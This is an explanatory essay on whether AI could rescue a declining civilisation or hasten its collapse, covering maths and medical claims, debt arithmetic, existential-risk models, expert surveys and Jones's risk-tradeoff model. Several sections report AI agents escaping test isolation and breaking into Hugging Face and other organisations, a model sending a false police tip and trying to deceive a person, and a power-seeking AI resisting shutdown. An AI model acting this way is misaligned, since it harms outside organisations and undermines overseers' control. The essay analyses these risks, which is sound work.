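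The claims of 2026 are much stronger. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results from an early version of its Astra model. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in October the company released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, and this time said how many problems it had attempted. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn or corrected some of the manuscripts because of errors.

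The most famous result concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that experts believe OpenAI's proof is correct but have learned very little from its 166 dense pages. They had hoped work on the problem would yield new tools for understanding turbulence, but so far it has not.

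OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but a person still has to confirm that the code matches the paper. A University of Cambridge team found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code still solves the problem, but in a different way from the paper.

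Some claims are harder to assess. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had settled part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it.

AI can already produce new mathematical ideas faster than people can absorb them. People's slowness may matter less if other AI systems can build on the results. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a finished proof in minutes, whereas a new drug has to be tested on patients.

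### Ageing and disease

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI, biology and medicine would make the progress that people alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei's forecasts include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

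Amodei observes that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often with little money, and many could have been made sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He infers that talent is scarce, and that enough AI scientists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

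This would compress a century of progress into a decade only if the rest of biology sped up as much. If major discoveries supply half of all progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, total progress is only 5.5 times as fast, and a century's worth takes about 18 years. If instead each advance spends half its time in discovery and half in testing, making discovery ten times as fast cuts the century only to 55 years. Amodei thinks most other progress follows from the major discoveries, which would bring the overall speedup closer to tenfold.

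He accepts that cells grow at their own speed and doubts that even powerful AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Trials of very effective treatments go faster, and regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. But COVID-19 makes people ill within days, whereas a treatment for ageing could take decades to test unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts a longer life.

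The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a Nobel Prize in 2024, but a protein's shape is only a starting point for a drug. Rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine designed with AI, has been tested in a trial of 71 patients with a fatal lung disease. After 12 weeks, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result justifies a larger trial, but with fewer than 20 patients on each dose, it does not show that the drug works.

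Some critics accept the medical forecast but object to rushing the development of AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom agrees that the prospects for much longer lives look excellent if people can build superintelligence that does what they want, but he objects to developers taking the risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Longer lives would also delay the fall in population. If births decline by 1% a year and everyone lives for L years, the number of people alive is

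births per year × (e^(0.01L) − 1) ÷ 0.01

Raising L from 80 to 160 makes the population 3.2 times as large for the same number of births. But because births keep falling, the population would return to its original size after about 117 years and then continue to decline as before.

Amodei expects longer healthy lives to transform the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American programmes for pensions and old-age health care. For that to happen, people would also have to work longer. In a stable population where people work from 20 to 65 and die at 85, there are 2.25 workers for every pensioner. If people lived to 105 and still retired at 65, there would be half as many workers per pensioner. If they retired at 85 instead, there would be 3.25.

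### Energy and public debt

Scarce resources or pollution cause the collapses in the World3 model. AI could make both less of a threat by finding better materials for batteries and solar cells, but so far it has proposed many more materials than have become products. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced about 380,000 new crystals that its software predicted would be stable. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a sample and found little sign of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

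Better technology doesn't necessarily reduce total energy use. If AI cut the energy needed per unit of output by 3% a year while output grew by 6%, energy use would double in about 25 years. The world would then need a lot more clean power, but officials and landowners often take years to approve new power lines, however good the engineering is.

Faster growth seems likelier to help with public debt. The yearly change in debt as a share of GDP is roughly

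(r − g) × debt share + deficit before interest

where r is the interest rate and g is economic growth, both after inflation. Suppose a government owes 120% of GDP, roughly the American figure, and runs a deficit of 3% of GDP before interest. With r at 2.5% and g at 2%, the debt share rises by 3.6 percentage points a year. If AI raised growth to 5% and interest rates stayed the same, the debt share would stop rising.

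Interest rates would probably rise, because investors who expect faster growth demand higher rates, according to the formula that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used. If the interest rate rose by as much as the growth rate, the debt share would keep rising by 3.6 points a year, although the government would still gain on bonds it had already sold at low rates.

How fast spending grows matters more. If revenue is 17% of GDP and spending before interest is 20%, the gap closes in about six years when the economy grows by 5% a year and spending by 2%. It won't close if pensions and health care grow as fast as national income, and voters may well insist that they do. Musk's hope for the public finances therefore depends partly on retired people accepting a shrinking share of a much larger economy.

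### Would faster growth make a catastrophe less likely?

AI could help with pandemics by detecting new diseases early and speeding up vaccine development, but it could also help people design pathogens. Some argue more generally that faster progress lowers the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk for a while. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the idea that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet able or willing to prevent this.

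Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate of existential catastrophe at that level. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the total risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress) dA

The second integral adds up risk over levels of technology instead of years. If technology improves twice as fast, we spend half as long at each dangerous level, so X halves. If technology stops improving, the hazard rate stays above zero forever and a catastrophe is eventually certain. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the 300-year innovation pause that Hanson thinks likely would carry a 26% risk of catastrophe.

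This works only if the hazard rate eventually falls close to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it might, using a model in which technology raises both potential consumption and the hazard rate, and society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Poor societies give up little. As people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Long-term survival is possible only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, is above 1, as economists often estimate it to be.

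In the worked example, γ is 1.5, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead removes the risk of those ten years, which comes to 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 1.1%. This raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points.

The gain is small, so the jump must be very safe to be worthwhile on these grounds. AI that moved technology ahead by ten years but itself carried more than a 1.1% risk of existential catastrophe would make survival less likely. If AI took humanity past all the remaining danger at once, it would make survival more likely as long as its own risk was below 35%. The argument therefore supports a risky AI only if that AI would make the world far safer soon afterwards.

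AI also fits the model badly. The halving of risk applies when every technology speeds up together, but AI might help people design pathogens years before it helps them distribute vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk that comes from introducing a technology rather than from having it, as in Russian roulette. In the simplest version, going faster does not change the total risk, but it increases the risk if simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones. Much of the danger from AI could be of this kind, because developers learn what a new system will do partly by running it.

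According to *Summary*, a forum post about the philosopher David Thorstad's work, Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treats consumption as the source of the danger, although new technology probably causes the worst risks. In the 2024 model, technology itself is dangerous, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises another objection, that society could spend a larger share of its resources on safety without changing the speed of growth.

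In an updated version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but, as they acknowledge, a poor one against regulating AI, because in their model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

War is harder for AI to prevent. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace, since it can help aggressors as much as defenders. He proposes that democracies gain a clear lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that join them. This could deter an attack, but a rival that expected to fall permanently behind might attack early.

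### Weak institutions

Amodei suggests that AI could help everyone claim the public services they are entitled to, make courts more consistent and help citizens find compromises. Bad services make people cynical about government, so better ones might restore some trust. He admits that these ideas are vague and that he is much less confident in them than in his medical forecasts. AI also makes propaganda and surveillance cheaper, which would strengthen some governments in ways their citizens don't want.

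If AI helps everyone write a well-argued appeal, courts could become overworked like the code reviewers. A court benefits only if it can decide more appeals. Judges could use AI too, but if they start approving its drafts without reading them, the court will be faster and less trustworthy.

Of the pressures in Turchin's theory, competition for places at the top of society looks especially hard for AI to remove. AI could relieve a government's debts, and it might raise wages, but it cannot satisfy everyone who wants a high rank, because a high rank is valuable only if most people don't have it.

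### Falling births and cultural drift

AI might make it easier to have children, since robots could take over housework and better fertility treatment could let women have children later in life. But it could also reduce births, since people have tended to have fewer children as they became richer, and artificial companions could make family life less appealing. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right to blame modernity for falling birth rates, more technology seems unlikely to reverse the fall. Nobody has yet shown that AI raises or lowers birth rates.

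Robin Hanson sees low fertility as a symptom of what he calls cultural drift. Customs change partly by chance, much as genes do. When the world had thousands of fairly separate peoples, those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy more successful neighbours. Today educated people in most countries share much of one culture, and wealth protects them from the consequences of harmful customs, so these customs can last much longer.

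Hanson argues in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* that large enough payments to parents would raise births, and that governments could borrow the money at no cost to themselves. He fears that elites would still refuse, because a real recovery in births would reduce things they value, such as gender equality, long schooling and late marriage. His theory is hard to test. He also judges a culture by how well it reproduces itself, but many people would rather keep those values even if it meant a smaller population.

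AI could make this drift worse. Greater wealth would give people even more protection from the effects of harmful customs, and if billions of people took advice from the same few AI systems, cultures might become still more alike. AI could also reduce the drift, since small communities with cheap robots could support themselves and keep their own way of life. There is too little evidence to say which effect would be stronger.

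Loss of shared purpose raises similar doubts. Amodei argues that an activity doesn't become meaningless just because a machine does it better. He enjoys swimming and video games although other people are better at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. This is a reasonable answer for leisure, but many people also want others to need their work. Mathematicians were closing in on the Navier-Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its proof. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement complaining that AI companies' goals conflict with those of their profession.

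### Output without people

South Korea illustrates how AI might partly remedy decline. *Jesus Fernandez-Villaverde on Demographic Trends, Recent Macroeconomic Developments*, a 2023 Mercatus Center interview, includes his estimate that the country's population could fall from 51.8 million to 12 million. If machines doubled total output over the same period, the average Korean would be 8.6 times as rich. The government could pay its debts, and robots could look after the old.

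Greece and Sweden each sustain a language and a literature with fewer than 12 million people. But at a fertility rate of 0.7, the number of Koreans would not stop falling at 12 million. Five generations on from there, around 60,000 would be left.

AI would also remove the main economic reason to prevent population decline. The planner in Jones's model wants more children than parents do only because those children would produce ideas, and that reason disappears if machines produce nearly all the ideas. AI could therefore keep incomes rising while the population continues to shrink.

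That would rescue the people who remain. But for the Korean people to survive, birth rates would still have to recover, and AI's main contribution might be to lengthen lives, which could give them an extra century to do so.

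## How could AI hasten a collapse?

A singularity could remedy civilisational decline only if the transition to advanced AI does not itself cause a catastrophe. Some people who doubt that the transition will be safe fear superhuman systems that nobody can control, while others fear criminals, dictators or careless managers using ordinary chatbots.

### Loss of control

In the best-known scenario, a company builds AI that can plan and act by itself for long periods, but its goals differ from those the company intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and harder to achieve once switched off, so the AI acquires more of both resources and resists attempts to switch it off. If it is capable enough, people can no longer stop it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, such an AI need not be conscious or hostile, and not every capable AI would seek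 power.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the scenario into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
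| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Nobody can measure most of these probabilities, and doubling the third would double the result.

Sceptics reply that disobedient AI is a bad product, so companies have a strong incentive to find and fix such failures while their systems are still weak. That works only if weak systems fail visibly, as many did in 2026, and the companies understand why.

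### AI agents that exceeded their tasks

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that about 700 agents took part and that no person had ordered the attack. The agents were trying to succeed at the tasks OpenAI had set them. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the tests, and it conceded that it could have acted sooner on warning signs in the preceding weeks.

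Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is about one run in 47,000, a rate at which ten million runs would produce about 200 break-ins. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. By late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

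Most of the cases with published details did little harm. For example, one Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a more worrying case. During a British government test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person, and it was very hard to divert even after Anthropic told it that real people were involved.

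None of the affected organisations in India had noticed the intrusions, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. They found out because the AI companies reviewed their own records and told the government. If an AI company had not checked its records, or had not reported what it found, the victims might never have known.

Critics of the industry blame lax security, and Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Those connections explain how the agents reached outside systems, but not why they broke into them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent a repeat. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of those who investigated the attack for METR,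 calls it "a major warning shot".

The incidents are good evidence that today's agents will break rules to complete a task, even when nobody wants them to. They are much weaker evidence that AI has lasting aims of its own or could survive a determined effort to shut it down. OpenAI stopped its agents and later paused some of its work. In Carlsmith's table, the incidents mainly support the third step and a mild version of the fourth.

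### Misuse, and the cost of breaking one link

Misuse requires only that AI obey the wrong person. Someone who wants to kill on a large scale could get from AI the expertise to make a biological weapon, though the disease would still have to spread faster than doctors could contain it. Expertise has been an obstacle before. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on one of its models because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people seeking such weapons.

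The best reply is that an attacker needs more than advice. Laboratory work takes practical skill, suppliers can screen orders, and AI may also speed up vaccine development. But defenders have to protect everyone against every attempt, so this reply is more reassuring about a typical attempt than about thousands of them.

There is already some evidence of AI being misused for cyberattacks. India's computer emergency agency has described a campaign in which criminals used AI tools to shorten the time between breaking in and doing damage, previously several days. Defenders can use similar tools to find flaws first, though a small company may take months to fix them.

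Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also make its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to damage only one. He gives the financial system and a virology laboratory as examples of targets.

The growth model described earlier can show how lopsided this is. If tasks with a share s of GDP become x times as productive, and ε is the elasticity of substitution, then

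new output ÷ old output = [(1 − s) + s × x^(−(1−ε)/ε)]^(−ε/(1−ε))

The table applies this to software, again taking its share of GDP as 2%.

| Change in software | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes infinitely productive | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| Loses half its productivity | −3% | −2% | −2% |
| Loses nine-tenths of its productivity | −51% | −15% | −7% |

At the elasticity Jones prefers, 0.3, perfect software would add 1% to output, while losing most of the software we have would halve it.

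These losses last only as long as the damage, and most outages are short. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights, but most firms were working again within days. A cyberattack could cause a collapse only if it did damage faster than people could repair it, for example by wrecking equipment that takes years to replace.

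### States and companies that stop needing people

Humanity could also lose control without any AI breaking a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting.

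In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, little of the money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would risk losing to rivals that did not.

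Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy. Suppose output grows twentyfold but people come to control only a tenth of it. They could buy twice as many manufactured goods as today, but if they had to bid against AI companies for a fixed amount of land, they might get only a tenth of it.

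*Position* (2026) compares such a government to oil states like Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, which do not depend on taxing their citizens' work, and says that most of their people live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off but have little say in government. They are a better example of relative disempowerment. Norway also gets part of its income from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil and has remained one.

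Replacing people with AI may be most dangerous in the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with AI because it is faster and possibly cheaper. People can refuse orders or doubt a machine's output. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. In 1917 the Tsar fell after soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to suppress.

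One reply, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are evidence for this view, because most do no paid work yet receive a large share of public spending in every rich democracy. But their governments still need other people's work, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs almost none of its citizens to work.

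A stronger objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in them slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in reality people would notice, organise and fight back, and the course of events could change or reverse.

Jedlička's objection is historically convincing but not entirely comforting, because he expects the anticipation of advanced AI alone to provoke major social conflict. If he is right, a quiet loss of control is less likely, but a violent struggle over AI is more likely.

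### Job loss and unrest

If AI replaces workers faster than new jobs appear, wages fall behind the rest of the economy and people blame the government. Turchin's theory would predict unrest, especially if many of those who lost out were graduates who had expected good careers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) extends this scenario to the point where people cannot afford what they need to survive.

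Young workers are the first group to check for job losses caused by AI. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University updated their study of American employment. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and if these workers make up 2% of the workforce, the gap is only about 0.4% of all employment. Higher interest rates, or overhiring by technology companies in 2021, may also explain some of the gap.

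AI could still disrupt a labour market that is calm now. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe. A fall in junior hiring also means fewer experienced workers in ten years, whether or not AI can replace them by then.

Governments can prevent much of the harm by taxing those who gain and paying those who lose. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, and large public payments kept most households solvent. American unemployment was higher still in the early 1930s, and the country's democracy survived, while Germany's did not. The same shock can produce a welfare state or a dictatorship, so unemployment forecasts alone are of little use in judging the risk of collapse.

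### Concentration of power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes what he calls a tail risk, in which governments that badly want growth exempt AI companies from ordinary laws. The companies use this advantage to take over much of the economy, and because AI matters for defence, they become partners of the security services. They can then punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access to AI. Once machines can work and fight for them, the elite no longer need anyone else. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for most people's fate would be what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

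He also suggests that governments are desperate for new technology because they have promised more in pensions and health care than they can afford. If so, the hope that AI will rescue a declining society could make the transition more dangerous, because governments that believe nothing else can save them will be reluctant to restrain AI companies.

Carvalho concedes that this degree of concentration depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading companies. Several companies now compete, and anyone can download some fairly capable models. This competition is the best protection against an AI monopoly, but it also puts AI within reach of more criminals. A government that restricts access to prevent misuse may strengthen the few companies that still have access.

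### Mediocre AI and worse public knowledge

Even mediocre AI can do serious damage if people trust it too much. Hospitals, airlines and ministries might replace experienced staff with AI that costs much less and looks just as good to managers who don't know the work. The remaining experts would spend their days correcting its mistakes, and with few junior jobs left, hardly anyone would be training to succeed them. Society would gradually get worse at treating patients or running a power grid, and at noticing the decline. At the extreme, a government that relied on a faulty AI system to detect missile attacks might start a nuclear war by accident.

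There are small signs of such misplaced trust. Courts have caught lawyers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied increasingly approved code without comment. Carvalho adds that people who expect to lose to AI may stop learning difficult skills, so machines would overtake them partly because they had become less skilled. The danger would remain as AI improved if people's trust in it grew faster than its ability.

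Some mistakes correct themselves. A plane crash leads to an investigation, and an airline that keeps crashing planes goes out of business. But the effects of bad teaching or research may take decades to show, and by then nobody may know the cause. This route therefore leads more naturally to slow decline than to sudden collapse, unless AI is in charge of weapons.

In *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, Nafeez Ahmed argues that ecological, energy and economic crises are already destabilising politics, and that a society needs reliable information to deal with them. He warns that governments and corporations could use AI to manipulate people just when good judgement matters most. The result, he writes, could be "breakdown, a new dark age, or even collapse". He also thinks AI could help societies think and act together if they used it differently.

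Ahmed's claim that chatbots were already close to their peak now looks wrong. He wrote when GPT-4 was new and said OpenAI was not working on a successor. His argument about information depends instead on the existing order being close to failure, which the theories of collapse discussed earlier do little to support.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way AI could hasten collapse even in a healthy society. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could spread and refine such an idea without that limit, and faster than people could learn to resist it. People eventually became wary of spam and crude propaganda, so they may adapt again. But if they adapt by distrusting everything, they will also ignore true warnings about a pandemic or a war.

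### Electricity and a financial bust

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected about 945 by 2030. Steady growth between those two figures would put 2026 at roughly 550. These figures include ordinary internet services as well as AI. The share varies widely between countries. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

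If a grid cannot keep up with demand, prices may rise, blackouts may occur or coal plants may stay open longer. These are serious local problems, but data centres account for well under 1% of the energy people use, because electricity provides only about a fifth of that energy. At the projected growth rate, data centres would take about 24 years to reach half of today's electricity use. If their demand doubled every year, they would take less than five, and the competition for resources that Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin in earnest. In Tainter's terms, AI is a new layer of complexity that uses many resources, and it makes a society more fragile if it uses more than it saves.

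AI could also disappoint investors. Companies that had borrowed to build data centres would then fail to repay their loans, share prices would fall, and governments with large debts would collect less tax. After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the American recession that followed was mild. The crisis of 2008 was far worse because banks had bought or financed so many of the bad loans. An AI bust could be as bad if banks and insurers were heavily exposed, but even the 2008 crisis did not come close to ending advanced industry. A bust would also delay transformative AI and any rescue it might bring.

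### Extinction, collapse or slow decline?

Even a global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Most of these routes cannot meet that standard. A pandemic spreads less easily once survivors are few and scattered, and a war ends when nobody can go on fighting it. An AI system whose goals involved removing people could keep looking for survivors, so loss of control is the most direct route to extinction.

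| Route | More likely bad outcome | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Break-ins and sabotage | Extinction |
| Biological attack | Severe pandemic | Collapse, and possibly extinction |
| Cyberattack | Days or weeks of disruption | Collapse, if damage outpaces repair |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow decline in people's influence | Permanent disempowerment, then extinction |
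| Job loss and unrest | Political crisis | Collapse through civil war |
| Concentration of power | Oligarchy | Permanent tyranny |
| Mediocre AI and bad information | Slow decline | Collapse through nuclear war |
| Electricity shortage or financial bust | Recession | Long stagnation |

These placements are judgements, and one route can lead into another. A financial bust might bring a reckless government to power, and unrest might persuade a government to hand policing to machines. Giving AI a lot of authority is not an existential catastrophe if people can still take it back.

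### How likely do experts think the worst outcomes are?

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the average 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. This second question is narrower, and an event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these answers are rough impressions.

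People also drop the question's wording when they repeat survey results. Ahmed writes that more than half of researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. In that survey too, the median was 10% for the narrower question but only 5% for the general one.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and superforecasters debated such risks for months. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

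| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Many of the experts had chosen to study AI because it worried them, which may have raised their estimates. The superforecasters had excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record on questions about 2100. The superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks in the same tournament. All the forecasts, from both groups, were made before ChatGPT was released.

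The institute later brought 11 people who were worried about AI together with 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a drastic fall in human well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics also thought advanced AI could be dangerous, but they mostly expected the danger to take much longer to arrive.

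## How much risk of extinction would escaping decline be worth?

People who agreed that AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction might still disagree about whether great wealth was worth that risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Chad Jones (2023) calculated how much risk a person with consistent preferences should accept for faster growth. The same method can show how much risk escaping decline would be worth, if we assume that civilisation declines without AI.

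### When to switch off a risky AI

In Jones's model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year it runs there is a chance δ that it kills everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run it. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if people survive, they consume the same amount every year afterwards.

Set today's consumption at 1. After T years' worth of AI, consumption is c = e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, of a year lived at consumption c, with death counting as zero. People then choose T to make this as large as possible:

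e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c), the chance of dying times what life is worth. It brings g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the utility of each extra unit. The cost and the gain are equal when

u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)] = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

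In typical American estimates, the life of a 40-year-old is worth about $10 million. Spread over 40 more years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the $40,000 an average American consumes annually. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. They should therefore run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to g/δ times annual consumption.

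How fast it rises depends on γ, which again measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value. It also measures risk aversion, since someone who would hardly notice a second fortune has little reason to bet the first one on getting it. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Setting the value of a year of life at 6 today gives

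- γ = 1: u = 6 + ln c, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln c
- γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1

Jones assumes that growth, g, is 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. If the annual extinction risk, δ, is 1%, g/δ is 10. With log utility, ln c must reach 4, so consumption grows 55-fold over 40 years, and the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, 7c − 1 reaches 10 after only four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher.

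| Risk aversion | Years of AI at 1% annual risk | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

At an extinction risk of 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on, however relaxed they are about risk. The two values are equal when the risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year.

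Jones calls his two risk rates "completely made up". With log utility, moving from the lower rate to the higher one changes the best choice from running AI for 40 years to never starting it, and nobody can measure the risk nearly that precisely. The table is therefore useful for finding out why people disagree, but governments can't use it to decide what to do. The model also assumes that people can switch the AI off whenever they like, which they could not do if they had lost control of it.

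### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second model, Jones has people choose once whether to adopt AI. If they adopt it, they face the whole risk of extinction immediately and, if they survive, enjoy faster growth from then on. If they refuse, consumption keeps growing at 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 (almost log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
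| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

For someone with γ = 2, a growth-theory singularity is hardly better than 10% growth. Utility equals 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today (c = 1) and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now, and ordinary growth will eventually bring most of that gain. Log utility (γ = 1) has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implausible, and like many economists he prefers values of γ above 1.

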